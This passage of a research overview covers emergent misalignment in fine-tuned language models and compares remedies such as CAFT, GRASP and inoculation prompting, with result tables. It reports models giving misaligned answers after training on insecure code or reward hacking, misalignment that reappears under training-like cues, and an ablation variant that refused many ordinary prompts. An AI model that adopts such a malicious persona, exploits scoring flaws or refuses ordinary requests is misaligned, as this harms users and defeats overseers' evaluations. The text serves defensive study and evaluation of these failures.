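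In Sun and Troitskii's classifiers, keeping only the largest parts of the fine-tuning change preserved task performance and weakened the shortcut, the reverse of what these assumptions predict. Choosing one of a few labels may be too simple a task for the second assumption to hold.

### Other explanations

The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. On this view, the model loses restraints it learned in earlier training and doesn't need to acquire a malicious persona. Fine-tuning in general can't be the whole explanation, because secure code had no such effect. But the two controls don't rule out that insecure code erodes alignment more than secure code does.

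A harmless dataset is a harder test for both accounts. In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused emergent misalignment, but training on popular tastes did not. Unpopular tastes are consistent and surprising, as the persona account requires, but nothing in the data connects them with harm, so the model presumably learned that connection in earlier training. A correlation in the fine-tuning data may therefore explain why a model learns an odd persona, but not why that persona is harmful.

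Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model matters. They could predict how aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal activations on the test questions beforehand. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. These results are compatible with the spurious-correlation account, but they suggest that the outcome depends on the model's existing associations as well as on how the data was collected.

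### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. Someone must first identify directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. One version of the method finds candidate directions by principal component analysis (PCA), and the other uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many separate features. CAFT removes the identified directions from the activations during fine-tuning, much as Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from a reward model's features, so training can't reduce the loss by using the concept.

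Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that this removes the concept completely, even where the task needs it. A model might, for instance, use its knowledge of attackers to recognize a vulnerability. Their alternative, GRASP, blocks only new reliance on the concept:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, compute the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of the change. Discard the rest of the result.
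3. Start again from the original model. At every training step, remove the part of each matrix's gradient $g$ that lies along the saved direction:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. The original weights keep whatever they already contained along this direction. The method takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.

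GRASP needs no labels, but it blocks the largest direction regardless of what it represents. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise developers to inspect the direction and judge whether it is worth removing, which still requires human knowledge of the task.

They first tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on the insecure code. The last column of the table shows how often the model wrote vulnerable code on new coding tasks. A higher score is better because writing vulnerable code was the training task. The original model scored 39.9%.

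| Method | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones removed | Misaligned answers, all | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE | 2.4% | | 87.3% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs, GRASP kept 98% of the ordinary model's task performance with no measured misalignment. The ordinary model was trained for only about two epochs, and GRASP kept 92% after two. The misalignment test used 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions, so a true rate of up to about 0.4% on those questions is still possible.

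The second test used a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model and 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. This is a drop from roughly 20 to 4 in a set of 800 answers, so the exact factor, about fivefold, is uncertain. The model followed the bad-advice style on medical questions as closely as before.

In the third test, the training data was 3,407 Reddit documents about finance, of which 70% leaned right and 30% were neutral. On unrelated political topics, the model's average score for leaning right (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning but only to 0.397 with GRASP, less than half the increase. For financial substance, the model scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. The original model scored 1.69, so both methods made it worse at the task as well as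 more right-leaning.

The neutral documents also give this dataset minority examples. GPT-4o had already labelled each document's political lean, so upweighting the neutral ones was possible, but the comparison doesn't include it. The three tests also don't include a run that blocks a random direction, which would help show how much the choice of direction matters.

### Inoculation prompting

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes on the original answers, and leaves the instruction out when using the model.

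Tan and colleagues tested this on data with two traits that always occurred together. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new prompts but often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. A single sentence supplied the information missing from the data. The effect wasn't perfectly selective, because the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less.

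Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If the model already expects to answer in Spanish, Spanish answers cause little loss and training has little reason to change its behaviour in general. Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for this. Let $T(M,C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. Then

$$T(M_s,C_0)-T(M_0,C_0)=k\,\big[T^*-T(M_0,C_s)\big]$$

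where $M_0$ is the original model, $M_s$ is the model trained with instruction $s$, $C_0$ is an ordinary prompt, $C_s$ is a prompt with the instruction, and $T^*$ is the level of the trait in the training answers. The factor $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the original model never answers ordinary prompts in Spanish but does so 90% of the time when told to. If all the training answers are in Spanish and $k=1$, the trained model will use Spanish on 10% of ordinary prompts, compared with 100% after ordinary training.

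The formula predicts that the instructions that bring out the trait most strongly in the original model will work best. In four of five cases, Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.57 between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked. In the fifth, the original model had no instruction tuning, and none of the instructions brought out the trait.

Their restaurant-review test had the highest correlation, at 0.90. The shortcut in that test is to give high ratings to reviews that mention ambiance. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with an instruction saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse, so the benefit didn't come from just adding a sentence. Each prompt also listed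 the concepts in the review, which made the shortcut unusually easy to describe. But the method also worked when they based the correlation on food and left out the list.

The inoculated model had still learned the shortcut, but fine-tuning had linked it to the instruction that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment. When the test prompt included that instruction, the model was less accurate than one trained without inoculation.

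Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, reward hacking (answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored) and unpopular tastes, while the models kept the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that framing insecure code as educational works the same way, by giving an innocent reason for the security holes.

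Each remedy replaces group labels with a different kind of information:

| Method | Information used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Unlabelled examples from the missing groups, and a few labels | Someone must be able to collect such examples |
| CAFT | Directions that someone has identified as the unwanted concept | The concept must be known, and the task may need it |
| GRASP | The assumption that the unwanted trait is the largest change | The largest change may be the task |
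| Inoculation prompting | A written description of the trait | The trait must be known, and the model must follow the instruction |

### Comparing the scores with worst-group accuracy

Studies of emergent misalignment usually report how often a judge model rates a model's answers as misaligned, averaged over a few general questions. This resembles the average accuracy that worst-group accuracy was meant to improve on. A low rate on these questions doesn't guarantee a low rate on other prompts, because the bad behaviour may depend on the context.

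Dubiński and colleagues found large differences in model behavior between contexts. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions with and without a cue from the training data. The cue was a mention of fishing or the sea for the recipe model, and an instruction to format the answer as a Python string for the code models.

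| Model and training data | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The recipe data shows why harmless examples don't always help. It has poisonous recipes with fish and safe recipes without fish, but no safe recipes with fish. Adding more safe recipes without fish lowers the misalignment rate on ordinary questions but leaves the group of safe recipes with fish empty.

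Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data became misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. Inoculated models also became misaligned when given the inoculation instruction, harmless instructions of a similar form, or even instructions with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but remained when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers produce internal activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than the wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer variant that uses an invented word in its instructions and is also sensitive to such cues.

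Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured GRASP's misalignment rates on general questions without cues from the training data, so the zero rates they reported may not hold on prompts that resemble that data.

The closest equivalent to worst-group accuracy would be to measure the misalignment rate $r_c$ separately in each context $c$ and report the highest:

$$\max_c\, r_c$$

The contexts should include ordinary questions, prompts that resemble the training data and, for an inoculated model, the inoculation instruction. For GPT-4.1 trained on 90% insecure code, the worst-context score would be at least 43.3%. This score covers only the contexts that testers thought to try, whereas a Waterbirds tester can list all four groups.

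Testers also need to report task performance, because a model that refuses every request never gives a misaligned answer. In the medical test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried removing the unwanted direction only when the model was answering. This reduced misalignment to 0.3%, slightly lower than with GRASP, but the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general prompts and engaged with only a third of the medical ones.
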